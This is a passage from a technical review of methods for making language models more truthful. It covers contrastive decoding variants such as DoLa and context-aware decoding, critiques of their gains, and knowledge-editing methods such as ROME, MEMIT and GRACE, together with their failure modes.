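where $\gamma$ sets the strength. As in proxy-tuning, this multiplies each probability by a ratio before normalising, here $p/p_{\text{weak}}$ raised to the power $\gamma$. The ratio contains no outside evidence about which answer is true.

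Suppose a weakened version of the brain model gives the myth a probability of 0.80, the truth 0.10 and "I don't know" 0.10. Dividing the original model's probabilities by these gives ratios of 0.75, 3 and 1. At strength 1, the truth rises from 0.30 to 0.62 and the myth falls from 0.60 to 0.31.

Ratios are unreliable for very unlikely tokens. A stray token with a probability of 0.001 in the full model and 0.00001 in the weakened one has a ratio of 100, while an obvious next word that both versions give 0.95 has a ratio of 1. This is a serious problem for methods that use only the term in brackets as the score, because the stray token would win. Most methods therefore add a plausibility cutoff, which keeps a token only if

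$$p(y) \ge \kappa\,\max_w p(w)$$

With the usual $\kappa$ of 0.1, the threshold in this example is 0.095, and only the obvious word meets it. Whenever the full model gives one token more than ten times the probability of any other, the contrast can't change the choice.

### What the program subtracts

The original contrastive decoding, from 2022, subtracts a smaller model's predictions from a larger model's. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) compares this with its own method, which subtracts predictions from an early layer of the same model. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's activations go through the output step that produces logits. DoLa also puts an early layer's activations through that step, which gives the distribution the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

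The idea is that facts tend to emerge in a model's later layers. When a model completes a sentence about the capital of Washington State, the wrong answer "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer, while the right answer "Olympia" becomes more probable in later layers. Subtracting an early layer's predictions from the final layer's therefore favors "Olympia".

For each token it generates, DoLa compares the final layer's distribution with those of candidate early layers and chooses the layer with the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. It then scores each possible next token by subtracting its log-probability at the chosen layer from its log-probability at the final layer, with a cutoff of 0.1.

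Chuang and colleagues tested both methods on TruthfulQA with Meta's first LLaMA models, which had only been pretrained. The smaller model always had 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Subtracted | True | Informative | Both | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33B | Nothing | 62.5% | 69.0% | 31.7% | 38.1% |
| 33B | Smaller model | 81.5% | 45.0% | 36.7% | 62.7% |
| 33B | Early layer | 56.4% | 92.4% | 49.1% | 8.2% |
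| 65B | Nothing | 50.2% | 84.5% | 34.8% | 19.1% |
| 65B | Smaller model | 75.0% | 57.9% | 43.4% | 44.6% |
| 65B | Early layer | 54.3% | 94.7% | 49.2% | 4.8% |

Subtracting the smaller model made answers more truthful largely by making the models decline more often. DoLa made models decline less often. On the 33-billion-parameter model, it lowered the share of true answers but raised the share that were both true and informative by 17 points, because the model answered many more questions. Across four sizes of LLaMA, DoLa raised the share of true and informative answers by 12–17 points.

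Subtracting the smaller model also reduced the 65-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics from 51.2% to 44.0%. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the same kind of contrast improved step-by-step reasoning, in several cases with a much smaller model of 1.5 billion parameters. However, it lists factual recall as a remaining challenge.

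Training the weakened copy to make errors comes closest to making truthfulness the only difference between the two versions. But the developer needs labelled falsehoods to train the copy, so mistakes in the labels carry over into the corrected outputs. If the training set wrongly includes "virtually all of it" as a falsehood, the copy will be more likely to give that answer, and the subtraction will suppress it.

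Context-aware decoding is for cases where the prompt includes a passage, such as a recent news report, but the model can still give the answer it memorised in training. The weakened version is the same model answering the question without the passage. The difference between the two versions' predictions is the effect of the passage, and the method amplifies it.

### How the contrast breaks a right answer

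The passage doesn't always favor the right answer. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, give the example of a question about who plays Zooey in the film *I Love You, Man*. The passage contains the words "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly with ordinary sampling but gave the character's name under context-aware decoding. These made-up probabilities show how that can happen at strength 1:

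| Answer | With passage | Without passage | Ratio | After contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zooey Rice (wrong) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.00 | 0.62 |
| Rashida Jones (right) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Other | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

The model already knew the answer, and the passage mainly added a second name, which cut the odds of the right answer against the wrong one from 8 to 1 down to 2 to 1. The contrast divides the odds by four again, leaving them at 1 to 2. Any strength above 0.5 puts the wrong answer first. The cutoff doesn't help, because it removes only answers with a probability below 0.06.

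The ratios are the same as in the brain example, but with the right and wrong answers swapped. The contrast favors answers that are more probable under the full model than under the weakened version, whether they are true or false.

### Contrasting the instruction and the passage separately

Lee and colleagues designed their factorised method, published in November 2026, to turn fewer right answers into wrong ones. They observed that context-aware decoding removes the passage and also has to rewrite the instruction to answer from it. They therefore changed these one at a time, either reversing the instruction ("ignore the passage") or swapping in the passage from another question.

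Across six models, swapping the passage lowered the log-probability of the model's answer a median of 22 times as much as reversing the instruction did. The instruction mattered mainly when the passage contradicted what the model had memorised. When the two agreed, the instruction's median effect was 59% smaller, while the passage's was only 31% smaller. A program can therefore apply a strong contrast between the original and reversed instructions without changing many answers that were already right.

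The factorised score gives each change its own strength:

$$s(y) = \log p(y) + \gamma_D\,\big[\log p(y) - \log p_D(y)\big] + \gamma_E\,\big[\log p(y) - \log p_E(y)\big]$$

Here $p_D$ is the distribution with the reversed instruction and $p_E$ is the one with the other passage. Lee and colleagues set $\gamma_D$ to 1 and $\gamma_E$ to 0.5 after trying several values on separate questions.

The experiments covered six models from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on five benchmarks. Three benchmarks use ordinary passages, which state the true answer. The other two use counterfactual passages, which state a false answer, and count that false answer as correct. A method repairs an answer if the benchmark marks the ordinary sampling answer wrong and the method's answer right, and breaks an answer if the opposite happens.

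| Method | Counterfactual, repaired | Counterfactual, broken | Ordinary, repaired | Ordinary, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | 26.0% | 3.1% | 15.0% | 7.1% |
| Other passage only | 20.8% | 3.0% | 17.5% | 5.0% |
| Reversed instruction only | 21.5% | 3.7% | 20.1% | 5.3% |
| Factorised | 22.1% | 1.8% | 17.9% | 3.7% |

The repaired shares are percentages of the wrong answers and the broken shares are percentages of the right ones, so they can't be compared directly. If a model starts with 75 right answers out of 100 on ordinary passages, context-aware decoding breaks about five and repairs about four. The factorised method breaks about three and repairs four or five.

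On ordinary passages, context-aware decoding lowered the average score from 74.7 to 72.6, while the factorised method raised it to 75.5. That small gain depends on Mistral 7B, which scored 7 points higher with the factorised method than with ordinary sampling. Four of the other five models scored slightly lower. Mistral tends to answer in full sentences, which the contrast shortens, and answers with fewer extra words score higher. Without Mistral, the factorised method lowered the average by about 0.4 points and context-aware decoding by about 2.6.

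The factorised method also tolerates a poor choice of strength better than context-aware decoding does. At twice the chosen strength, it lowered the score on ordinary passages by 1.2 points, compared with 7.7 for context-aware decoding. However, the factorised method runs the model on three prompts for every token, which makes generation take about three times as long.

Another approach is to contrast only when it seems necessary. One earlier variant of context-aware decoding skips the contrast if the model is confident either with or without the passage. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this variant neither helped nor hurt much, changing average scores by 0.3 points on counterfactual passages and 0.1 on ordinary ones.

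Checking the answer against the passage worked better. *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps an ordinary answer if its exact words occur in the passage and uses contrast only to replace the others. On ordinary passages, this made only 4 of 24,639 right answers wrong and raised the average score by 2.3 points. On counterfactual passages, it raised the average score by 12.5 points. The check can still accept a wrong answer, since "Zooey Rice" and "Rashida Jones" both occur in the passage.

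### Faithfulness to a false passage

On the counterfactual benchmarks, a repair can turn a true answer into a false one. One question asks who plays Captain Phasma in *Star Wars: The Force Awakens*, but the benchmark's creators had replaced the actor's name in the passage with "Paige O'Hara". With ordinary sampling, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "Gwendoline Christie", which was scored as wrong. With either context-aware or factorised decoding, it gave the answer the benchmark counted as right, "Paige O'Hara".

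These benchmarks therefore measure faithfulness to a source, not truth. The numbers in the Zooey Rice table could equally come from a model that gives a probability of 0.80 to the true answer, that people use virtually all of their brains. Putting an article that repeats the ten percent myth in the prompt lowers that probability to 0.60. The contrast then makes the myth the most probable answer, which a counterfactual benchmark would count as a correction.

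Faithfulness is still useful when the developer has reason to trust the passage more than the model. A reliable document could supply a birthday the model never learned, and contrast would make the model more likely to use it. Contrast can also help when the passage lacks the answer. On such questions, where the prompt asked for the reply "unknown", the factorised method raised the share of correct replies from 44.1% to 50.0%. But Lee and colleagues warn that a system should check passages from sources it doesn't control before using their method.

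### Gains and losses from contrasting layers

DoLa isn't given a passage to follow, so its tests measure truthfulness more directly. In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai kept DoLa's score but changed how it picks the early layer. DoLa's choice of layer varies less than its design suggests. With LLaMA 7B on TruthfulQA, it selected layer 16, the earliest candidate, more than 80% of the time.

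Sakai and colleagues instead chose the layer using attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. One of their three rules picks the layer whose attention pattern differs most from the final layer's. Another picks the layer with the most spread-out attention, and the third picks the layer with the most concentrated attention.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with scoring answers without contrast. The attention columns use the first rule. TruthfulQA here is multiple choice with one correct option. In FACTOR, a model must pick the factually correct continuation of a text from four candidates, with texts taken from Wikipedia and the news.

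| Model | TruthfulQA, DoLa | TruthfulQA, attention | Wikipedia, DoLa | Wikipedia, attention | News, DoLa | News, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | +9.3 | +8.8 | +3.8 | +4.1 | +3.5 | +3.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | +2.2 | +3.9 | +3.7 | +3.8 | +1.8 | +2.0 |
| LLaMA 33B | +1.6 | +0.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 | +1.0 | +2.8 |
| LLaMA 65B | +2.5 | +1.5 | −1.7 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +2.4 |
| Gemma 7B | +5.3 | +5.3 | +2.8 | +3.6 | +0.8 | −0.7 |
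| Mistral 7B | +4.3 | +4.2 | +4.0 | +3.9 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.0 | +4.0 | +3.5 | +3.5 | +0.3 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +6.8 | +6.3 | +5.1 | +4.5 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +7.2 | +3.7 | −12.0 | −12.4 | −21.2 | −23.7 |
| Phi-2 | +4.9 | +6.5 | +3.9 | +4.2 | +3.9 | +3.6 |

Subtracting an early layer usually helped, but the gains on TruthfulQA were smaller in the three larger LLaMA models than in the smallest. Testing only on TruthfulQA would have missed that Gemma 2 2B got much worse at picking correct continuations. Its TruthfulQA accuracy rose, but it lost 15–24 points on news texts with DoLa and all three attention rules.

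Choosing layers by attention made little difference in most models. It helped more on versions of TruthfulQA with several correct options. For LLaMA 7B, the share of probability on true options rose from 40.4% to 56.5% with DoLa and to 62.8% with the rule that picks the most concentrated attention. But the rule that picks the most spread-out attention lowered LLaMA 33B's accuracy on the single-answer version from 30.4% to 29.0%. All these tests score prewritten answers, so they don't measure what the models would write themselves.

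### Critiques from image questions

Researchers have also used contrastive decoding with vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures and sometimes describe objects that aren't there. Visual contrastive decoding subtracts the model's predictions for a noisy copy of the picture from its predictions for the original. According to two critiques, the gains come from side effects.

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) examines a benchmark of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of which have the answer "yes". On one set of pictures, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model answered "yes" to only 39.2% of the questions, with 87.1% accuracy. Visual contrastive decoding raised these figures to 46.4% and 88.6%. On another set, where the model already answered "yes" too often, the method increased its "yes" answers further and lowered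 accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

This happens because a model given a noisy picture tends to answer "no", so subtracting its predictions favors "yes" whether or not the object is there. Yin and colleagues imitated this effect by forcing a "yes" whenever "yes" and "no" had similar probabilities. On the first set of pictures, this raised accuracy to 89.6%, more than the contrast did.

Their second explanation is the plausibility cutoff. In one example, the model assigned a probability of 91.2% to the right answer, "no", and 8.8% to "yes". Sampling from these probabilities would give the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. A cutoff of 0.1 removes "yes", since 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%, so the model always answers "no". The contrast contributes nothing to this improvement, and greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, gives the same result.

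Across three models, the cutoff alone raised accuracy by 1.2–1.6 points over ordinary sampling. Two contrastive methods that use the same cutoff gained about as much, 0.4–1.9 points. Visual contrastive decoding gained 1.3–2.8 points and beat the cutoff in every comparison, though sometimes by only 0.1 points. Yin and colleagues' conclusion that the cutoff accounts for nearly all the gains is therefore too strong for visual contrastive decoding. That method's tendency to produce "yes" answers may, however, explain some of its gain beyond the cutoff's.

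In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (July 2026), Bendre, Gupta and colleagues tested whether the contrast distinguishes between questions. On a yes-or-no question, the contrast adds a number to the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits. They replaced that number with its average over all 9,000 questions, so every question got the same shift. Greedy decoding without the contrast was about 85.5% accurate.

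| What the weakened version has | Contrast | Same average shift for every question |
|---|---|---|
| A noisy picture | 85.04% | 86.48% |
| A misleading instruction | 85.04% | 84.93% |
| Only the least informative parts of the picture | 85.89% | 86.43% |

For two of the three methods, the constant did better than the contrast it replaced. The best constant reached 86.86%, but the researchers chose it using the same questions, so the average shift is a fairer comparison.

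When the model wrongly said "yes", the contrast with the noisy picture pushed 96.5% of these answers further towards "yes". One reason is that the noisy picture still contains information about the object, and information that both versions share tends to cancel in the subtraction. A probe on the model's activations for the noisy version still ranked pictures that contained the object above those that didn't 78% of the time.

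With ordinary sampling, 57.4% of LLaVA's captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture. The figure was 57.2% with visual contrastive decoding, 53.4% with the cutoff alone and 50.0% with greedy decoding. Replacing the contrast with random noise of a similar size, while keeping the cutoff, gave 51.4%.

### What carries over to text

The warning about the cutoff also applies to text methods, because they use the same formula. When a method is compared with random sampling, its gains may come from a safer way of picking tokens rather than from a more truthful model. For example, *Thinking by Subtraction* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies contrast only where the model is unsure of the next token, and reports accuracy gains of about 3–5% on competition mathematics. It used sampling as the baseline, so greedy decoding alone might have produced some of the gain.

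The constant shift carries over less well. It works on yes-or-no questions because the same two answers recur, but a fixed offset can't supply the answer to an open question. Contrast can still change how a text model generally responds, which may be enough to raise a truthfulness score. Subtracting a smaller model from LLaMA 33B made it decline to answer 62.7% of the TruthfulQA questions, and a fixed preference for declining might have had a similar effect.

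Cancellation also depends on what the weakened version lacks. Adding noise to a picture leaves some of its information, while removing a passage leaves none. An early layer falls somewhere between these two cases. If that layer already gives the true answer a higher probability than the alternatives, DoLa will subtract part of the model's support for that answer.

The defenders' best reply is that contrast also improves on greedy decoding, which has no randomness for a cutoff to remove. In Lee and colleagues' tests with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the factorised method raised the average score over greedy decoding from 55.9 to 66.6 on counterfactual passages and from 72.3 to 74.6 on ordinary ones. Their method doesn't use the plausibility cutoff, and sampling at a lower temperature, which also favours the most probable tokens, produced almost none of the improvement. This is good evidence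 that contrast makes models follow a passage more closely, though Mistral's shorter answers may explain the gain on ordinary passages.

The critics' argument about greedy decoding is weaker when applied to truthfulness. It can't explain DoLa's gains on multiple-choice tests, which involve no sampling. *SH2* (2024), which applies contrast after repeating the hardest tokens of the prompt, also found that LLaMA 7B's multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA rose as the contrast received more weight. But these results come from models with little or no post-training.

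The large gains disappeared on a model trained to follow instructions. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) compared DoLa and contrastive decoding with greedy decoding on Llama 3 8B Instruct, counting answers that were both true and informative. The best of seven DoLa settings scored 60.0%, against 61.0% for greedy decoding on the same 200 questions. On 100 questions, contrastive decoding scored 57% to greedy decoding's 59%. It raised the share of true answers from 66% to 93% but lowered the share of informative ones from 69% to 61%.

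Differences of one or two points on so few questions mean little, and Sun had to reimplement DoLa because the official code didn't work with the model. Scores also depend on the judge model. One judge passed 61.1% of the greedy answers to all 817 questions, while another passed 39.4% of the same answers. Still, a gain as large as the 12–17 points Chuang and colleagues reported would probably have shown up even in samples this small.

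## Editing a single fact in the weights

Knowledge editing replaces one fact by making a small change to a model's weights or memory, which contrastive decoding leaves unchanged. It differs from fine-tuning more in aim than in technique. Fine-tuning usually aims to improve many answers, whereas an edit should change one fact and keep the rest. Some editing methods fine-tune the model on a single example and limit how far the weights can move.

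Researchers write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, give the example of a model that still names Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, although Jakub Pachocki now has the job. The subject is OpenAI, the relation is "chief scientist", and the edit replaces the object. A good edit has to pass several tests:

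| Test | Question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edit success | Who is the chief scientist of OpenAI? | Jakub Pachocki |
| Generality | Who holds the post of chief scientist at OpenAI? | Jakub Pachocki |
| Implied facts | Where was OpenAI's chief scientist born? | Poland, not Russia |
| Locality | Who is the CEO of OpenAI? | Sam Altman, as before |

The changes that an edit makes, or should make, to other facts are its ripple effects.

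### A layer as a store of keys and values

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where a model recalls facts. They gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's tokens, which made the right answer less likely. Then they restored the original activations one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Across 1,000 facts, the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network mattered most at the last token of the subject's name. These layers seem to take in a representation of the subject and output some of what the model has learned about it.

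Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats a weight matrix $W$ in one of these layers as a key-value store. The key is a vector $k$ that represents the subject, and $Wk$ is the value the layer returns. To edit the fact about OpenAI's chief scientist, ROME first runs several texts ending in "OpenAI" through the model and averages the activations that reach $W$ at the end of the name. The average is the key $k_*$.

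Next it finds a value $v_*$ that produces the new answer. With the weights fixed, it adjusts the layer's output by gradient descent until the model completes "The chief scientist of OpenAI is" with "Jakub Pachocki". A KL penalty keeps the model's predictions after "OpenAI is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still describes OpenAI as a company.

Finally, ROME changes $W$ so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and disturbs the other stored values as little as possible:

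$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records which directions the keys of other text commonly use, estimated from Wikipedia. The change is a single column times a single row, which is what "rank one" means. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output moves by this fraction of the change at $k_*$:

$$\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

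Suppose keys have only two components, the edited subject's key is (1, 1), and another subject's key is (1, 0). If $C$ were the identity matrix, the other subject's value would move half as much as the edited subject's. If many subjects use the first component, so that $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, it moves only a tenth as much. ROME therefore changes the weights mostly in directions that few other subjects use. Subjects with similar keys still interfere with each other, as Kaplan and colleagues found with name-like invented places in ordinary fine-tuning.

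Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of false facts that a model is unlikely to produce already. They counted an edit as successful if the new object became more probable than the old one. In GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeded on nearly all of 7,500 facts and on 96.4% of rephrasings. For related subjects that should keep the old answer, that answer remained more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer succeeded on every fact, but related subjects kept the old answer only 40.4% of the time.

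ROME edits work in only one direction. An edit that makes a model name Pachocki as OpenAI's chief scientist doesn't also make it answer "OpenAI" when asked where Pachocki works. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to correct many facts.

### Thousands of edits

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the idea to many facts at once. Their method, MEMIT, looks for the weights with the smallest total squared error over the old and new facts together. The solution adds this to $W$:

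$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, and the columns of $R$ are the differences between the values the developer wants and the layer's current outputs. $C_0$ takes the place of $C$ and includes a factor that sets how strongly to protect old facts. For one new fact, the formula is the same as ROME's except that the denominator $k_*^{\top}C_0^{-1}k_*$ becomes $1 + k_*^{\top}C_0^{-1}k_*$. The layer's output therefore moves only part of the way to the new value, whereas ROME makes it match exactly.

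MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it edits six layers. The edit to the first layer closes a sixth of the gap, the edit to the second closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until the edit to the last closes the rest.

After 10,000 edits with real facts, GPT-J answered 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of the rephrasings correctly. Its accuracy on unrelated questions fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. After applying ROME 10,000 times in a row, the model answered only 21.0% of the edited questions and 0.9% of the unrelated questions correctly.

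Developers usually discover errors one by one, so they can't make all their edits in a single batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) made successive edits to GPT-J with ROME and MEMIT and found that both methods steadily damaged neighboring facts. The model withstood many more edits with MEMIT than with ROME before it broke down, but some MEMIT edits failed from the start.

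### Corrections outside the original weights

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan et al., 2022) introduced GRACE, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and attaches a list of corrections to one layer. For each error, GRACE stores the activations that entered the layer as a key and learns a replacement output as the value. Each key has a radius. If the activations for a later question fall within the radius of the nearest key, the layer outputs that key's value. Otherwise the model runs as it did before.

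When a new correction is close to an existing key and has the same answer, GRACE widens that key's radius. If the answers differ, it adds a new key and sets both keys' radii to half the distance between them.

The researchers used GRACE to make 1,000 successive corrections to a question-answering model with 60 million parameters. The model then scored 0.96 on the corrected questions, where 1 is a perfect match, and its score on its original test fell from 0.72 to 0.69. Fine-tuning on the same corrections gave 0.82 on the corrected questions and 0.56 on the original test. GRACE needed only 137 keys because many corrections shared an answer. When the researchers corrected 1,392 biography sentences that had little in common, it needed 1,341.

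GRACE leaves unrelated answers mostly unchanged as long as the radii are small, but a rephrased question whose activations fall outside the radius still gets the old answer.

### Facts that should follow

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests what else changes when an edit succeeds. One example gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The edited model should also name Prince as Carminowe's sibling, and name Carminowe when asked about the siblings of "Prince Roger Nelson". It should still name Tyka Nelson as Prince's sister and give the same name for his mother as before.

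Even though the researchers counted only edits that had worked and questions about facts the model had known beforehand, methods that change the weights averaged only 38–66% accuracy. Edits carried over well to a subject's other names, with at least 86.8% accuracy, but often failed to carry over to logical consequences. After editing with ROME, GPT-J answered 53.8% of the questions about logical consequences correctly for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Popular subjects have more facts connected to them, so more facts need updating after an edit.

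Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than editing the weights. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, it beat ROME by 29 points on average. Its failures were also safer: in a sample of them, the model abstained 71% of the time and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer 18% of the time, compared with 45% and 34.5% for ROME.

### Editing errors that models really make

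CounterFact tests edits that replace truths with falsehoods, and other benchmarks use true facts without checking whether the model already gets them right. Huang and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B correctly answered 37–61% of the questions in three common benchmarks before any editing. A high score after editing is therefore a poor measure of how many errors the edits fixed.

The HalluEditBench benchmark contains only questions that a model answered incorrectly. The questions come from Wikidata facts, and each has only one right answer. There are about 2,000 for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, or more than 6,000 in total, across 9 domains such as art, health and geography.

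FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, had scored almost 100% on the older benchmarks, but it corrected only about 60% of the errors in Llama 2 and Mistral. MEMIT's score also dropped. GRACE corrected the most errors, followed by putting the fact in the prompt, and both did better than any method that changes the weights.

The answers Llama 2 already knew can't explain the whole drop. On a benchmark where it began at 47%, fixing 60% of its errors would raise its score to about 79%, not 100%. The errors in HalluEditBench may be harder to fix, or the scoring may be stricter. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that some editing methods do much worse when the model has to write its answer freely, without the test supplying the correct earlier tokens.

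GRACE's corrections didn't generalize when Huang and colleagues asked about the same facts in other forms, including rephrased, reversed, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The models could already answer some of these before editing, and they answered fewer correctly after GRACE. The methods that change the weights either helped a little or made the answers worse. Only putting the fact in the prompt clearly improved them.

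On questions that needed two to six steps of reasoning, most methods left the models less accurate than before editing. Putting the fact in the prompt helped slightly at best, and the model then abandoned the corrected answer more readily than with other methods when a user insisted it was wrong.

### Edits that ignore the word "not"

Liu and colleagues suspected that editing often teaches a model to associate a name with a target word without changing what the model treats as true. They edited models to output English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. Then they had the models complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". If the edit had worked as intended, "English" should have become an unlikely continuation.

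They made 2,000 edits from each of four datasets with each of nine methods. These are the results for MEMIT in Llama 3 8B:

| Dataset | Target word after "is" | Target word after "is not" |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% |

The other eight methods showed a similar pattern. The researchers also edited the model with the negated sentence, "is not English", and then tested it on the sentence without "not". On Multi-CounterFact, the model still produced the target word 81.5% of the time.

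The result is less surprising given that these methods change what a layer returns at the last token of the subject's name. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at "Darrieux" are the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not". The edit pushes towards "English" either way, and only processing at later tokens can take account of "not".

One weakness of the negation test is that an unedited model could also complete the sentence with "is not English", since Darrieux's mother tongue really was French. But the model could name many other languages, so this probably doesn't account for rates as high as 69%. The low rate on Wiki-CounterFact shows that the failure is not universal, although the researchers describe it as a collapse on all four datasets.

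A second test avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues asked edited models whether statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true or false. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5 7B produced the new answer to 93.4% of the Multi-CounterFact prompts but judged only 37.3% of the statements correctly. That is worse than guessing, which suggests the model often still relied on the old fact.

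### Edits that later training erases

Developers often fine-tune a model again after correcting it. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) measured how many edits survive this fine-tuning across 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data, such as commonsense reasoning questions, was unrelated to the edited facts.

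The table shows average edit success after 1,000 ZsRE edits. AlphaEdit, a later method related to MEMIT, allows only weight changes that leave the outputs for a large sample of existing keys unchanged.

| Model | Editor | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
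| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

Full fine-tuning hardly affected the edits in GPT-J but erased most of those in Llama 2. The researchers also counted how many individual edits stopped working. The highest share they report is 25.27%, for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits in GPT-J followed by LoRA. Average success in that case fell from 89.8% to 50.0%. Losing a quarter of the edits can't explain a drop that large, so the two measures must score answers differently.

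Fine-tuning can undo many of AlphaEdit's edits without changing the edited weights. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned only the layers of Llama 2 that AlphaEdit had not edited, success on 1,000 CounterFact edits fell from nearly 100% to 60.3%. The rest of the network must have stopped supplying the right keys or using the values in the same way. Cheng and colleagues suggest a different reason that the edits are fragile: they occupy directions the model doesn't otherwise use, where fine-tuning can overwrite them freely.

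Fine-tuning can erase an edit without restoring the old answer. One edit replaced Paris with Philadelphia as the place where the engraver Laurent Cars worked, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". The edits that survived tended to have common words as their targets, such as "English" or "piano".

### Predicting and limiting ripple effects

If developers knew which facts an edit would disturb, they could protect or test those facts. *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) presents CLaRE, a method for predicting this before making the edit. For each fact, CLaRE takes the model's activations at the end of the subject's name, at the last of the layers thought to store facts. It then computes the cosine similarity between the edited fact's activations and those of every other fact. The more similar two facts' activations are, the more an edit to one should disturb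 the other, even if the facts concern unrelated subjects.

The researchers collected 11,427 facts and, for each of three models, compared CLaRE's predictions with what happened to 1,000 pairs of facts under five editing methods. The rank correlation between predicted and actual disturbance ranged from 0.70 to 0.92. On average, the correlation was 62.2% higher than for an earlier method that compares gradients. CLaRE was also 2.74 times as fast and used much less memory. The correlations may be lower in practice, because the researchers chose pairs that covered a wide range of disturbances. They measured disturbance by how far the logits or the old answer's probability moved, and a large movement doesn't always change the answer.

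Limiting the damage is harder, because an edit that spreads to implied facts can also spread to facts that should not change. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in GPT-J. Averaged over five existing editors, edits changed 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but they also turned the model's answers from right to wrong on 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same.

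Their own method, JNO, starts with a list of facts that should change with the edit and a list of facts that shouldn't. It then chooses the new values for all the changing facts together by minimizing

$$\sum_i -\log p(o_i \mid v_i) \;+\; \alpha\sum_i (1+d_i)\,\|v_i - Wk_i\|^2 \;+\; \beta\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\,\|v_i - v_j\|^2$$

The first term makes each value $v_i$ produce the right object $o_i$. The second limits how far each value moves, and is stricter when the subject's key resembles that of a protected fact (large $d_i$). The third keeps two values close together when their keys are similar (large $s_{ij}$), because one matrix can't easily return very different values for similar keys. If the chosen values still don't make the new answers likely enough, JNO doesn't make the edit.

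In Llama 3 8B, the two scores for keeping other facts unchanged were 72.4 and 63.8, compared with 58.7 and 49.7 for the best earlier methods. The three scores for spreading the edit to related facts also rose, by 5 to 9 points. Across three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all five scores improved by at least 7.0% in relative terms, while edit success fell by about 3%. Much of that fall came from the refused edits. Without refusals, edit success in Llama 3 rose from 96.2% to 98.9%, but the other scores dropped by about 6 points each.

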